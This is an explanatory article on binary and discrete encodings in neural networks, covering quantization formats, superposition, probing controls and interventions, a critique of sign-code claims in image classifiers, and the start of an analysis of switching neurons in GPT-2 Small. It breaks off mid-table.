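# Binary and discrete encodings in neural networks, and what they reveal about reasoning

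## What is binary in a neural network, and how its representations are read

A neural network is a mathematical function, built from many simple units, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or the next word. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, without anyone specifying the steps the network should follow. Interpretability research tries to find those steps by studying the numbers inside the network.

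The numbers inside a neural network are continuous, or nearly so. Yet researchers keep finding patterns in them that seem discrete, such as neurons that are either on or off, plus and minus signs that sort inputs into groups, or a handful of codes or states. A discrete encoding is a description that replaces the network's numbers with a limited set of values. It is appealing because a person can follow a table of ons and offs but not four thousand decimals. However, reducing any list of numbers to plus and minus signs will produce some pattern, which may come from the data, the measuring tool or categories the researcher already had in mind. It is harder to establish whether the pattern is part of the network's reasoning, which here means only the intermediate steps inside the network that causally lead from input to output.

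### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. With inputs 0.5 and 0.25, a neuron with weights 0.5 and −0.375 computes 0.25 − 0.09375 = 0.15625 and outputs that number, which is its activation for this input. A second neuron, with weights −1 and 1, computes −0.25 and outputs 0. A third, with weights 1 and 2, outputs 1.

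Neurons that process the same input in parallel form a layer. The list of their activations, here (0.15625, 0, 1), is called the layer's representation of the input because it is taken to carry information about the input or the task. The next layer takes this list as input. If that layer is a single output neuron with weights 4, 1 and 0, the network's answer is 4 × 0.15625 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.625. Large language models have dozens of layers with thousands of neurons in each, but the same terms apply.

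"Binary" here could refer to three things. The computer stores 0.15625 as a string of bits. The neurons also have binary states, which can be read as on, off, on by checking which activations exceed zero, or as plus, minus, plus by taking the signs of the sums before ReLU. The pattern of signs over a network's neurons is called its sign code. Finally, the layer may carry information about a yes-or-no fact, such as "this square is empty" in a network that plays a board game, though that fact might not have its own neuron.

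### The bits in which numbers are stored

Stored bits are the easiest to set aside. The format bfloat16, common in neural network hardware, uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The example activation 0.15625 equals 1.25 × 2⁻³, and the format adds 127 to the exponent before storing it, so the three fields hold 0, 01111100 (124) and 0100000 (one quarter). Engineers often save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. With 8-bit integers and a step of 0.01, the same activation is 15.625 steps, which rounds to 16. A 4-bit format offers only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, multiplied by a scale that neighbouring numbers share. If the largest activation in the example, 1, maps to 6, the scale is one sixth, and 0.15625 becomes 0.9375, which rounds to 1.

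| Format | Stored bits | Number read back |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0 01111100 0100000 | 0.15625 |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.01 | 00010000 | 0.16 |
| 4-bit float, scale 1/6 | 0 01 0 | about 0.167 |

The value barely changes, but the bit strings have almost nothing in common. Identical bits can also represent very different values. If the same sixteen bfloat16 bits are decoded under the older half-precision format, which has five exponent bits, they give 1.53125, nearly ten times as much. A bit string has no meaning without its format, so anyone who searched these bits for a network's concepts would be studying a number format.

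Language models tolerate this coarseness well. NVIDIA, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (words and word pieces) with most of its matrix arithmetic in 4 bits. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, compared with 62.62% for a reference model that NVIDIA trained in 8-bit arithmetic. Calling this a 4-bit result is a slight overstatement, because about 16% of the linear layers stayed in 16 bits and the tests were run in 16-bit arithmetic. Training diverged when every linear layer used 4 bits. Weights alone can use even fewer bits. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter model whose linear-layer weights are all −1, 0 or +1, with activations as 8-bit integers. It averaged 54.19 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 55.23 for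 the best full-precision model of similar size.

*Towards Green AI* (2026) finds that 8-bit versions of existing models mostly stay within 2.5% of the original's accuracy, while 4-bit versions vary much more. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) reports that behaviour shifts substantially at 2 bits. How much accuracy a model must lose at very low precision is still disputed, as *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) notes.

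Some evidence suggests that restricting a network's weights to two values does not make it learn a discrete, readable procedure. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. With the weights of its inner layers restricted to −1 and +1, the network showed the same wave-like, Fourier-type structure that earlier work had found in full-precision networks. If anything, it was harder to read because the structure was noisier. This is only one toy task, and Li did not identify the exact algorithm. Storing a model at lower precision also seems to have little effect on whether its neurons switch on. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model have about as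 many "dead" neurons, ones that never switch on, as the original.

### Features, directions and superposition

The states of neurons are only indirectly related to yes-or-no facts. A feature is a property of the input or task that a representation carries, such as whether a word is plural, a review is positive, or a square is empty. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions, or more generally as linear subspaces, in the space of activations. The classic example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the list for "king" from the list for "queen" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "man" from "woman", as if a single direction stood for gender. If the hypothesis holds, one can measure a feature by checking how far a representation extends along its direction, and change the feature by adding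 more of that direction. A yes-or-no reading also requires a cut-off along the direction, which the researcher often chooses.

It is an open question how far the hypothesis holds. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so permissive that it is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the test data. The choice of test data can change the result considerably. GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the items on one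 set of word analogies and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

Directions also let a layer carry more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and represents three yes-or-no features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Whenever a feature is present, the network adds its direction to the representation. Multiplying the representation by a feature's direction entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for that feature. With one feature present, its score is 1 and the other two scores are −0.5. With two present, each of them scores 0.5 and the third scores −1. Counting a feature as present when its score is above 0.25 therefore gives the right answer for seven of the eight possible combinations. It fails when all three features are present, because their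 directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the representation when no feature is present.

So superposition works when few features are present at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) studies the trade-off between the number of features, how many are active per input, and how precisely the next layer can recover them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls superposition linear when a linear decoder (in effect a weighted sum) can recover the feature, and non-linear when only a more complex decoder can. The three-feature example is non-linear and needs the cut-off, because no weighted sum alone returns exactly 0 or 1 in all seven of those cases.

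Neither neuron in that example represents a single feature. The first neuron's activation changes with all three features, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a rotation alone can also make neurons polysemantic, so polysemanticity does not prove superposition. If two features lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) of a two-neuron space, they do not overlap and there are as many neurons as features, yet both neurons respond to both features. A neuron's on or off state describes only one axis, and the feature of interest may lie along another. Sparse autoencoders are second networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and they are used to look for those other axes.

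### Probes and control tasks

To look for a property chosen in advance, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from a representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech. They ran sentences through ELMo, saved each word's representation at one layer, and paired it with the word's correct tag, one of 45. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's values for each tag and converts the 45 sums into probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct tags, without changing ELMo. If the probe is accurate on sentences outside the training set, the part of speech is decodable from the representation.

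However, decoding a property from a representation is only weak evidence that the network has computed that property. A probe with hidden layers is itself a neural network. If the representation preserves each word's identity, the probe can learn which tag goes with which word, and its accuracy then reflects what the probe has learned more than what ELMo has. Similarly, the pixels of a photograph contain all the information a classifier could extract from them, but containing the information needed to recognise a cat is not the same as recognising it.

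To address this, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. On the real task, a linear probe reached 97.2% and a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe fell to 71.2%, while the other reached 92.8%. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed real accuracy (97.2%) but lowered control accuracy to 80.6%. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second.

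Later researchers agreed that a control is needed but criticised this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word's tag can change with context ("love" can be a noun or a verb) while a control word's tag never does, which makes the control task unusually easy for a probe that memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective was rated the least selective under control tasks.

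Even the simplest kind of probe, which needs no training, depends on the choice of prompts. Its direction for a feature is the difference between the average representations of two contrasting sets of prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines directions of this kind that are meant to measure whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël built 36 pairs of wordings around identical task text. Across four models of one family, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending only on the wording. Four models is a small sample, but both positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other families. A researcher who reports only one wording may therefore unintentionally choose whether the score appears to rise or fall with model size.

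The direction that best recovers a feature can differ from the direction the network adds to represent it. If "cat" adds (1, 0) to the representation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8), a probe for "cat" that is unaffected by "happy" must point along (1, −0.75). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* therefore distinguishes the two kinds of direction.

### Interventions and untrained networks

A probe that passes all of these checks shows that the information is present, but the network may still not use it. In the small network above, a probe could recover the third neuron's activation perfectly, but the output neuron gives that activation a weight of 0.

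In a full-scale example, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026, *Anosognosia in LLMs*) trained linear probes to distinguish 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same language model. The probes performed at chance (33.3%) at the embedding layer, which was not quantized, but were almost always correct right after the first quantized layer. Rounding evidently leaves a trace in the activations, even at 8 bits, where models usually lose little accuracy (at 4 bits the loss can be severe). When the models were asked about their own precision, their answers did not reliably reflect it, and probes given only the models' written text were correct just under 40% of the time. A small trained add-on could later turn the trace into correct reports, but it failed on quantization methods not included in its training. The trace was therefore usable, but the models' answers made no visible use of it by default.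 Probing cannot rule out that another part of the computation uses it.

Finding out requires an intervention, which fixes chosen activations at chosen values in the middle of a run and lets the rest of the network proceed as usual. Setting an activation to zero is called ablation. Ablating the first neuron in the small network drops the output from 0.625 to 0, while ablating the third has no effect. In a large network, zero may be a value that the neuron never normally takes, so a common variant is to copy in the value it had on a different input and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, treat a pattern of activity as a representation only if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour as expected.

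They also show that a pattern's prominence in a network's activations can be a poor guide to its importance. They describe a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one with a simple linear rule and one with a highly non-linear rule. It answered both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy answer accounted for over half of the variation in activations and the hard one for about 5%. A researcher looking for the most prominent pattern would find the first and could easily miss the second. Interventions do not fully solve this problem, because people intervene on what they have already found. A strong intervention on one mechanism can also mask others that normally contribute.

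The remaining check, an untrained-network control, repeats the whole analysis on a network of the same design with random weights. Random layers scramble their input but often preserve most of the information in it, so a probe may perform fairly well on a network that has learned nothing. If the random network yields the same result, the result is little evidence of what training produced. The check is even more important for more elaborate tools. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) matched a proposed algorithm to randomly initialised language models using sufficiently flexible alignment maps, which are functions that translate a network's internal states into the algorithm's variables.

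With these tools in hand, one can put the same three questions to any discrete encoding.

1. Is the information decodable? The answer should come from a probe simple enough, or a control strict enough, that the score describes the representation. A trained network should also beat an untrained one.
2. Does the network use it? Only an intervention can show this, and the output has to change in the direction that the encoding predicts.
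3. Does the description match the steps of the computation better than its rivals do? A network can use a variable that several different algorithms have in common. Researchers have found at least two distinct procedures in networks that learned the same remainder arithmetic Li studied, and more than one algorithm can fit a single network. A discrete account therefore has to predict something that the competing accounts, including a plainly continuous one, get wrong.

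## The signs of neurons in image classifiers

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a bold claim for a discrete encoding in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *The Sign Code*, they argue that the output of large classifiers depends almost entirely on which neurons are positive and which are negative, and hardly at all on how strongly each neuron responds. They trained hundreds of networks, intervened on their activations and proved a theorem about when signs should be enough. This evidence strongly supports the claim that the signs in a classifier's last layer carry the class, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the network uses signs to reach its answer.

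### Sign times magnitude

Göring and colleagues write each neuron's output h as S × M, where the sign S is +1 or −1 and the magnitude M is the absolute value of h. For example, an output of −0.27 has S = −1 and M = 0.27. This split requires an activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output) that keeps the sign of the sum. They call such functions sign-preserving.

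ReLU, GELU, SiLU and tanh are all sign-preserving, although they treat negative sums differently. For a sum of −1, ReLU outputs 0, GELU about −0.16, SiLU about −0.27 and tanh about −0.76. Göring and colleagues count ReLU's zero as a minus, so for ReLU the sign code is the on/off pattern. Softplus is not sign-preserving because its output is always positive.

Geometrically, a neuron's weighted sum is zero along a flat boundary in the space of its inputs. The sign shows which side of the boundary an input is on, and the magnitude grows with its distance from the boundary. The sign code of a layer with a thousand neurons therefore shows which side of each of a thousand boundaries the input is on.

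### Earlier work on on/off patterns

In a ReLU network, the on/off pattern determines which linear formula the network applies to its input. The small network of the previous section computes 4 times its first neuron, plus its second, plus 0 times its third. For every input (x₁, x₂) that produces the pattern on, off, on, the output is 4 × (0.5x₁ − 0.375x₂), or 2x₁ − 1.5x₂. If the second neuron also switches on, the formula becomes x₁ − 0.5x₂. Researchers call a set of inputs with the same pattern a linear region, because the network applies a single linear formula throughout it. Inputs in the same region can still produce different outputs, because the formula depends on the values of x₁ and x₂.

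Much of the early research counted these regions to measure how complex a function a network could express. Davel and colleagues (2020), in *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers*, asked instead how much the patterns reveal about the class. They built three classifiers from the neurons' responses at each layer of a ReLU network, so discrete and continuous information can be compared directly within a layer. The first used only on/off states. For each neuron and class, it estimated how often the neuron was on for training images of that class, then summed the log probabilities over all neurons. The second used estimates of how the continuous values were distributed in each class. The third used the on/off estimate when a neuron was off and the continuous estimate when it was on.

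The same group found that on/off codes differ between early and late layers, and Mouton and Davel (2022) confirmed this in *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*. They trained networks with one to ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In the first layer, nearly every image had its own code. In the last layers of the deeper networks, one or two codes covered all the images of a class, and images of different digits did not share a code at any layer. Networks with only 20 neurons per layer did not always separate the digits. In the fifth layer of one of them, four oddly drawn 5s had the same code as 3,221 ordinary 3s.

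*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) compares on/off patterns to hash codes, the short strings that computers use to look up data. It tests whether different images get different codes and whether images of the same class get similar ones. To classify an image, it uses nearest-neighbour search, which finds the training images with the most similar codes and picks their most common label. On MNIST, this was 98.6% to 99.5% accurate across five convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

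As a control, He and colleagues tested a small network with random weights on MNIST. It also gave almost every image its own code, so unique codes are not a sign of learning. Classification from these codes was poor, however, and improved with training. They also fed random pixels to trained networks. More than 80% of the resulting codes were redundant, meaning that 100 random images would produce fewer than 20 distinct codes. The fine partition of the input space evidently depends on the kind of data the network learned from.

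Two other studies made networks binary on purpose. In *SHADE*, Blot, Robert and colleagues (2018) took classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced ReLU in one layer with a function with two possible outputs. A neuron output its average positive value if its sum was at least that large, and 0 otherwise. After they retrained the layers above, a residual network's accuracy fell from 93.24% to between 91.99% and 92.67%, depending on the layer. The largest loss in any of their networks was about 3.6 points. The layers above could therefore classify nearly as well with one bit per neuron, although they had been retrained and the cut-off was the average positive value rather than zero.

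Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, got a binary code by changing the training objective. They inserted a linear layer just before the output and added a penalty, γ‖z‖², on the size of its activations z. The usual classification loss pushes the classes apart, while the penalty pulls all activations towards zero. With a strong penalty, all images of a class ended up at practically the same point, and each neuron in the layer took one of two values, +a or −a. The classes sat at corners of a hypercube, the many-dimensional version of a cube. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli say they cannot explain why the points go to the corners, but suggest that opposite positions around zero may keep the classes as far apart as possible in a small space.

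On CIFAR-10 the method raised accuracy slightly, from 94.50% to 94.98%. The smallest disturbance that changed a prediction grew from 1.3% to 58.6% of the size of the input. Collapse to corners shows that a binary layer can work well for classification, but not that ordinary training leads to one, because the added penalty created the binary code.

### Reading the class from the last layer's signs

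Göring and colleagues used no such penalty in their main experiments. They trained plain feedforward networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer; ResNet-18, a residual network, in which each block adds its result to its input; and vision transformers. They combined these three designs with four activation functions, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes), five training-set sizes and three random starts, for a total of 540 models.

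For each model, they kept only the signs of the neurons in the last hidden layer and discarded the magnitudes, the earlier layers and the output weights. To classify a test image, they found the 15 training images whose signs differed from its signs in the fewest places and took a majority vote of their labels. In large networks, this method closely matched the full model's accuracy across designs, activation functions and datasets. In narrow or shallow networks, it was clearly less accurate than the full model. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap fell below 3 percentage points once a network was both deep and wide enough.

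In the feedforward networks that Göring and colleagues tested, the signs were informative well before neural collapse, an effect of very long training in which the activations for each class converge towards a single average point. After collapse, almost any summary of the activations would separate the classes, including their signs. But in these networks, the scatter within classes was mostly still larger than the scatter between them. A classifier that picked the nearest class average reached 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with about 80% for the networks themselves.

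This settles decodability for networks of this kind, with a few reservations. The reported gap compares overall error rates, so two classifiers with a gap of zero could still misclassify different images. A smaller check on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, was also less clear-cut than the main result. An eight-layer network with 256 neurons per layer had a gap of about 1 point, while one with 1,024 neurons per layer had a gap of about 5. Göring and colleagues place the wider network near the transition to the regime where signs suffice, but extra width was supposed to move it further into that regime.

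They also do not report sign-based accuracy for untrained networks. This omission matters because similar images get similar codes even before training. In a wide layer of random neurons, the share of signs on which two inputs differ grows with the angle between those inputs. This effect could explain part of the accuracy on MNIST, where images of the same digit look alike pixel by pixel. It is a less likely explanation for CIFAR-10, where photographs of the same kind of object often have little in common pixel by pixel.

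### Why width favours the signs

The theoretical part of *The Sign Code* explains why discarding magnitudes should do so little harm at the output. A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. The margin of one class over another is the difference between their logits. Each last-layer neuron contributes to this margin its activation times the difference between its weights for the two classes.

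Suppose three neurons have weight differences 1.0, −0.5 and −0.2, signs +, − and +, and magnitudes 1.3, 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose also that each neuron's magnitude averages 1 over the dataset. The margin is then the sum of the value it would have with average magnitudes and a residual that corrects for the actual ones.

| Neuron | Weight difference × sign | Magnitude | Full contribution | With average magnitude | Residual |
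|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | −0.2 | 0.12 |
| Sum | | | 1.62 | 1.3 | 0.32 |

The full margin is 1.62, the sign-only margin is 1.3 and the residual is 0.32, so both versions give the same class. They would give different classes only if the residual were below −1.3. For example, changing the magnitudes to 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 leaves the signs and the sign-only margin unchanged, but the full margin becomes 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the other class wins.

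Such reversals become rarer as the layer gets wider. If each neuron's sign adds a small amount m to the winning class's margin on average, d neurons add d × m. The residuals are deviations from an average, so positive and negative ones partly cancel. If they are roughly independent, their sum grows only in proportion to √d. With m = 0.1 and a typical deviation of 1, a hundred neurons give a sign-only margin of 10 and a total residual of about 10. Ten thousand neurons give a margin of 1,000 and a total residual of about 100.

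Depth is also necessary, because the signs must first favour the right class. Göring and colleagues found almost no bias towards the right class in feedforward networks with a single hidden layer, and even 4,096 neurons did not help.

Each image has a score Z, which is the sign-only margin divided by the typical size of the residual. This ratio is calculated against each rival class, and Z is the smallest value. The theorem shows that the share of images on which the sign-only classifier and the full network disagree is at most (C − 1) times the average of 1/Z², where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and a Z of 10 on every image, they disagree on at most 9% of images. If Z is 3 on every image, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

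The median Z was between about 4 and 10 in a range of feedforward SiLU networks, and the measured disagreement was below 10% in the deep, wide ones. For tanh networks the median was about 0.5, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. Göring and colleagues also report that the theorem does not certify ResNets, and they did not test it on vision transformers.

The correlations between the neurons' residuals averaged at most 0.10 in size up to a width of 256, but reached about 0.6 in some wider networks, which weakens the independence assumption there. Göring and colleagues attribute this to neurons that are effectively always on or always off. They point out that Z is already large in these networks, so the prediction still holds. But a sign that never changes carries no information about the image, so the informative part of the code in these networks is much smaller than the layer.

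Averaging over many neurons should also let a wide layer tolerate other kinds of independent error in its activations, including coarse rounding, which also does little harm to language models. The theorem therefore explains why one bit per neuron can be enough at the output, but it does not show that the network computes with signs in particular.

### Flipping signs and randomizing magnitudes

To find out whether the network uses the signs, Göring and colleagues ran two interventions on feedforward networks trained on SVHN and on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the sign experiment, they reversed the signs of a random fraction of activations in every hidden layer, kept the magnitudes, and let the changes spread through the rest of the network. In the magnitude experiment, they replaced the chosen magnitudes with the absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution, and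 restored all the signs at every layer to those recorded from an undisturbed run.

| Network | All magnitudes random, signs restored | 20% of signs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four activation functions | 93–95% accuracy | about 10% (chance) |
| Feedforward, tanh | loses about 2 points | about 10% |
| Feedforward, SiLU | loses about 32 points | about 10% |
| Feedforward, GELU | loses about 34 points | about 10% |
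| Feedforward, ReLU | loses about 36 points | about 10% |

The contrast looks overwhelming, but the two experiments are not alike. One restores the clean signs at every layer, while the other restores nothing.

Within a single layer, the two disturbances are about equally large. Their size can be measured by the cosine between the original list of activations and the disturbed one, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Flipping 20% of the signs leaves 80% of the neurons contributing positively to the cosine and 20% negatively, so it falls to about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the original magnitudes follow a half-normal distribution (the absolute values of normal draws), replacing all of them with fresh draws gives a cosine of 2/π, or about 0.64. These figures are calculated from the definitions, not taken from *The Sign Code*, and real magnitudes may not be half-normal.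 Still, they suggest that the difference in outcome comes largely from what happens after the disturbance.

After a flip, the next layer receives a distorted input, computes distorted activations and then has 20% of its own signs flipped. As a crude illustration, if every layer multiplied the cosine by 0.6, six layers would reduce it to about 0.05. The magnitude experiment prevents distortion from accumulating in this way. At full strength, every magnitude in the last hidden layer is random and every sign there comes from the recording, so nothing computed in the earlier layers of a feedforward network reaches the output. Randomizing every magnitude in every layer is therefore the same as randomizing those in the last hidden layer alone. This also holds for the ResNet, provided the replacement includes the output of its final block.

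The recorded signs also depend partly on magnitudes. Suppose two neurons are both on, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is positive if their activations are 0.6 and 0.5, but negative if they are 0.5 and 0.6. The incoming signs are the same in both cases, so the magnitudes alone determine the next sign. The undisturbed run used all of its magnitudes to compute the signs that the experiment later restores.

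Göring and colleagues acknowledge the asymmetry and defend it. They wanted to know whether the network needs any information from magnitudes beyond what the signs already contain. If they let random magnitudes affect later layers, some later signs would flip, and the experiment would disturb both signs and magnitudes. Reversing a sign leaves that neuron's magnitude unchanged, so they see no need for a similar correction in the sign experiment. They describe the magnitude experiment as a test of what remains when the signs are held fixed, not of whether the network could recover the signs.

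This is a fair defence of the magnitude experiment itself, but it does not justify the comparison. Flipping a neuron's sign preserves that neuron's magnitude but changes both signs and magnitudes in later layers. A matched comparison would flip signs only in the last layer, where the changes could not build up. On average, this would shrink each class's score, apart from a constant term, to about 0.6 of its value, so in a wide layer the winning class might well stay the same. Another test would randomize the magnitudes in one early layer, let the network recompute everything after it, and count how many later signs stay the same. Göring and colleagues report neither test.

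A ReLU neuron that is off outputs 0, and reversing the sign of 0 does nothing, so the flips never switch a neuron on. They only turn positive outputs into negative ones, which ReLU cannot produce. Taken literally, the magnitude experiment also assigns negative outputs to neurons that are off. Both interventions therefore push neurons outside their normal range, which may explain some of the damage.

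In the feedforward networks, the losses are largest for ReLU, GELU and SiLU, where the theorem works, and almost absent for tanh, where it fails. Göring and colleagues attribute this pattern to symmetry. For tanh, sums of +1 and −1 give outputs of equal size, but for the other functions the positive output is much larger. Random magnitudes erase this difference, while the theorem keeps it by using separate average magnitudes for plus and minus. So in these networks magnitudes are redundant only if each neuron's typical output size is already known for both its on and off states, a two-valued description that the signs alone do not supply.

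Despite these objections, the magnitude experiment shows something nearest-neighbour search could not: the network's own output layer, without retraining, can classify from last-layer signs with arbitrary magnitudes attached. It does so nearly perfectly in ResNets and tanh networks and well above chance in the rest. The ResNets may be resilient partly because their final step before the output averages each channel over all positions in the image, which also averages out random magnitudes.

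### A penalty that breaks up shared codes

The remaining experiment concerns generalization, or accuracy on images outside the training set. A network could memorise the training labels by giving each image an arbitrary code, but this would not help it classify new images. Göring and colleagues therefore measured how often a training image's nearest neighbours, by sign code, share its class. Across feedforward networks of many sizes, this purity rose with test accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.834, where 1 means that both measures put the networks in the same order).

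To test for a causal link, the researchers trained networks with a penalty for giving images of the same class similar codes. The penalty used a smooth substitute for each neuron's state, because signs change abruptly and are hard to train on. In an eight-layer SiLU network with 1,024 neurons per layer, training accuracy still reached 97%, but test accuracy fell to about 40% and purity to 0.34. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly, while the penalty had less effect on tanh networks.

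Göring and colleagues conclude that shared sign patterns within a class are necessary for generalization. Their experiment shows that a network can fit its training data while treating images of the same class as unrelated, and that it then generalizes badly, but it is less clear that the signs are responsible. For ReLU, SiLU and GELU, the stand-in was the set of neurons that were on rather than the plus/minus code, and the penalty pushed images of the same class to use different sets. Since these neurons also produce most of the activation, the images' continuous activations must have become dissimilar too. A theory based entirely on continuous representations would therefore also predict poor generalization.

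A penalty on the signs themselves, at the same nominal strength, either made training unstable or left enough overlap for some generalization to survive. Göring and colleagues argue that two codes can agree on only half their signs, no more than chance, and still have about a quarter of all neurons on in both. This reasonably explains why the stronger penalty was needed, but it also implies that what matters in these networks is which active neurons images share, which is not quite the same as the sign code. They acknowledge that the penalty may affect correlated properties.

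### Predicting the class and explaining how the network reached it

Even if the signs in the last layer determine the answer, they leave most of the computation unexplained, because the network has nearly finished by then. In a small CIFAR-10 network, He and colleagues found that codes from the last layer identified the class about as well as codes from the whole network, while codes from the first layer did poorly. In Mouton and Davel's deeper networks, a class had only one or two codes by the end. A code that stands for "3" on almost every image of a 3 just restates the answer. It contains nothing about the strokes that distinguish a 3 from a 5, or about how the network combined them.

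This computation happens in the transitions between layers, where the activations of one layer produce the signs of the next. Magnitudes are hardest to dismiss here, because the subtraction example shows that identical signs in one layer can lead to opposite signs in the next. Width may reduce this dependence on magnitudes, as it does at the output, and the same averaging argument could in principle apply at each layer. But the theorem covers only the last hidden layer, and the magnitude experiment doesn't test the transitions because it restores the signs.

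Mouton and Davel tried to make individual layers readable. They labelled each on/off code with the class of most of the images that produced it, then fitted a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as whether a certain neuron is on. A person can follow the tree from a layer's code to a class. However, the tree is a separate classifier, much like a probe, and the next layer does not necessarily use the same rules.

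A sign code also does not show what its individual bits mean. *The Sign Code* uses the signs collectively, to compute a distance between images or a sum of votes, and does not identify what a plus sign means for any one neuron. This is enough to predict a label, but explaining the network's steps would require identifying what it had detected and how that changed the next layer.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of tasks. Göring and colleagues tested small image benchmarks with at most 100 classes, and left large-scale models, language modelling and regression (predicting continuous quantities) to future work. Regression would be a particularly demanding test because errors in a classifier's scores don't affect its answer as long as the right class still scores highest, while similar errors would directly change a numerical answer.

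## Neurons that switch on and off in GPT-2

The research on sign codes does not explain what any single neuron does. Balogh's preprint *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) tries to do this for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Balogh claims that a few neurons act as a binary switch that determines whether a token needs heavy processing, while the processing itself stays continuous. Balogh calls this binary routing. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a critique. The statistical pattern in GPT-2 Small looks solid, but the experiments give little reason to think that these neurons route anything.

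### From activations to bits

GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. For each token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. A layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. Its feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token separately. The MLP computes 3,072 weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, passes each sum through GELU, and combines the resulting activations into 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream.

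Without GELU, the two rounds of weighted sums would collapse into one linear formula. Balogh therefore fitted the best linear approximation to the feed-forward layer and measured how far the approximation was from the true output at each token. A large distance means the layer does something to the token that no linear formula can.

A neuron counts as on, or firing, if its activation exceeds 0.1, which is close to a sign code with the cut-off slightly above zero. Balogh ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and searched the last layer, Layer 11, for neurons that fire at very different rates on near-linear tokens (the 25% with the smallest distance) and highly nonlinear tokens (the 5% with the largest).

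Seven neurons, which Balogh calls default-on neurons, fired on 75% to 99% of the near-linear tokens but only 16% to 26% of the highly nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 (N2123) showed the reverse pattern, firing on 0.4% of the near-linear tokens and 80.7% of the highly nonlinear ones. The preprint's central result comes from sorting all tokens by how many of the seven default-on neurons are on.

| Default-on neurons firing | Share of tokens | N2123 fires | Average size of layer's output |
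|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
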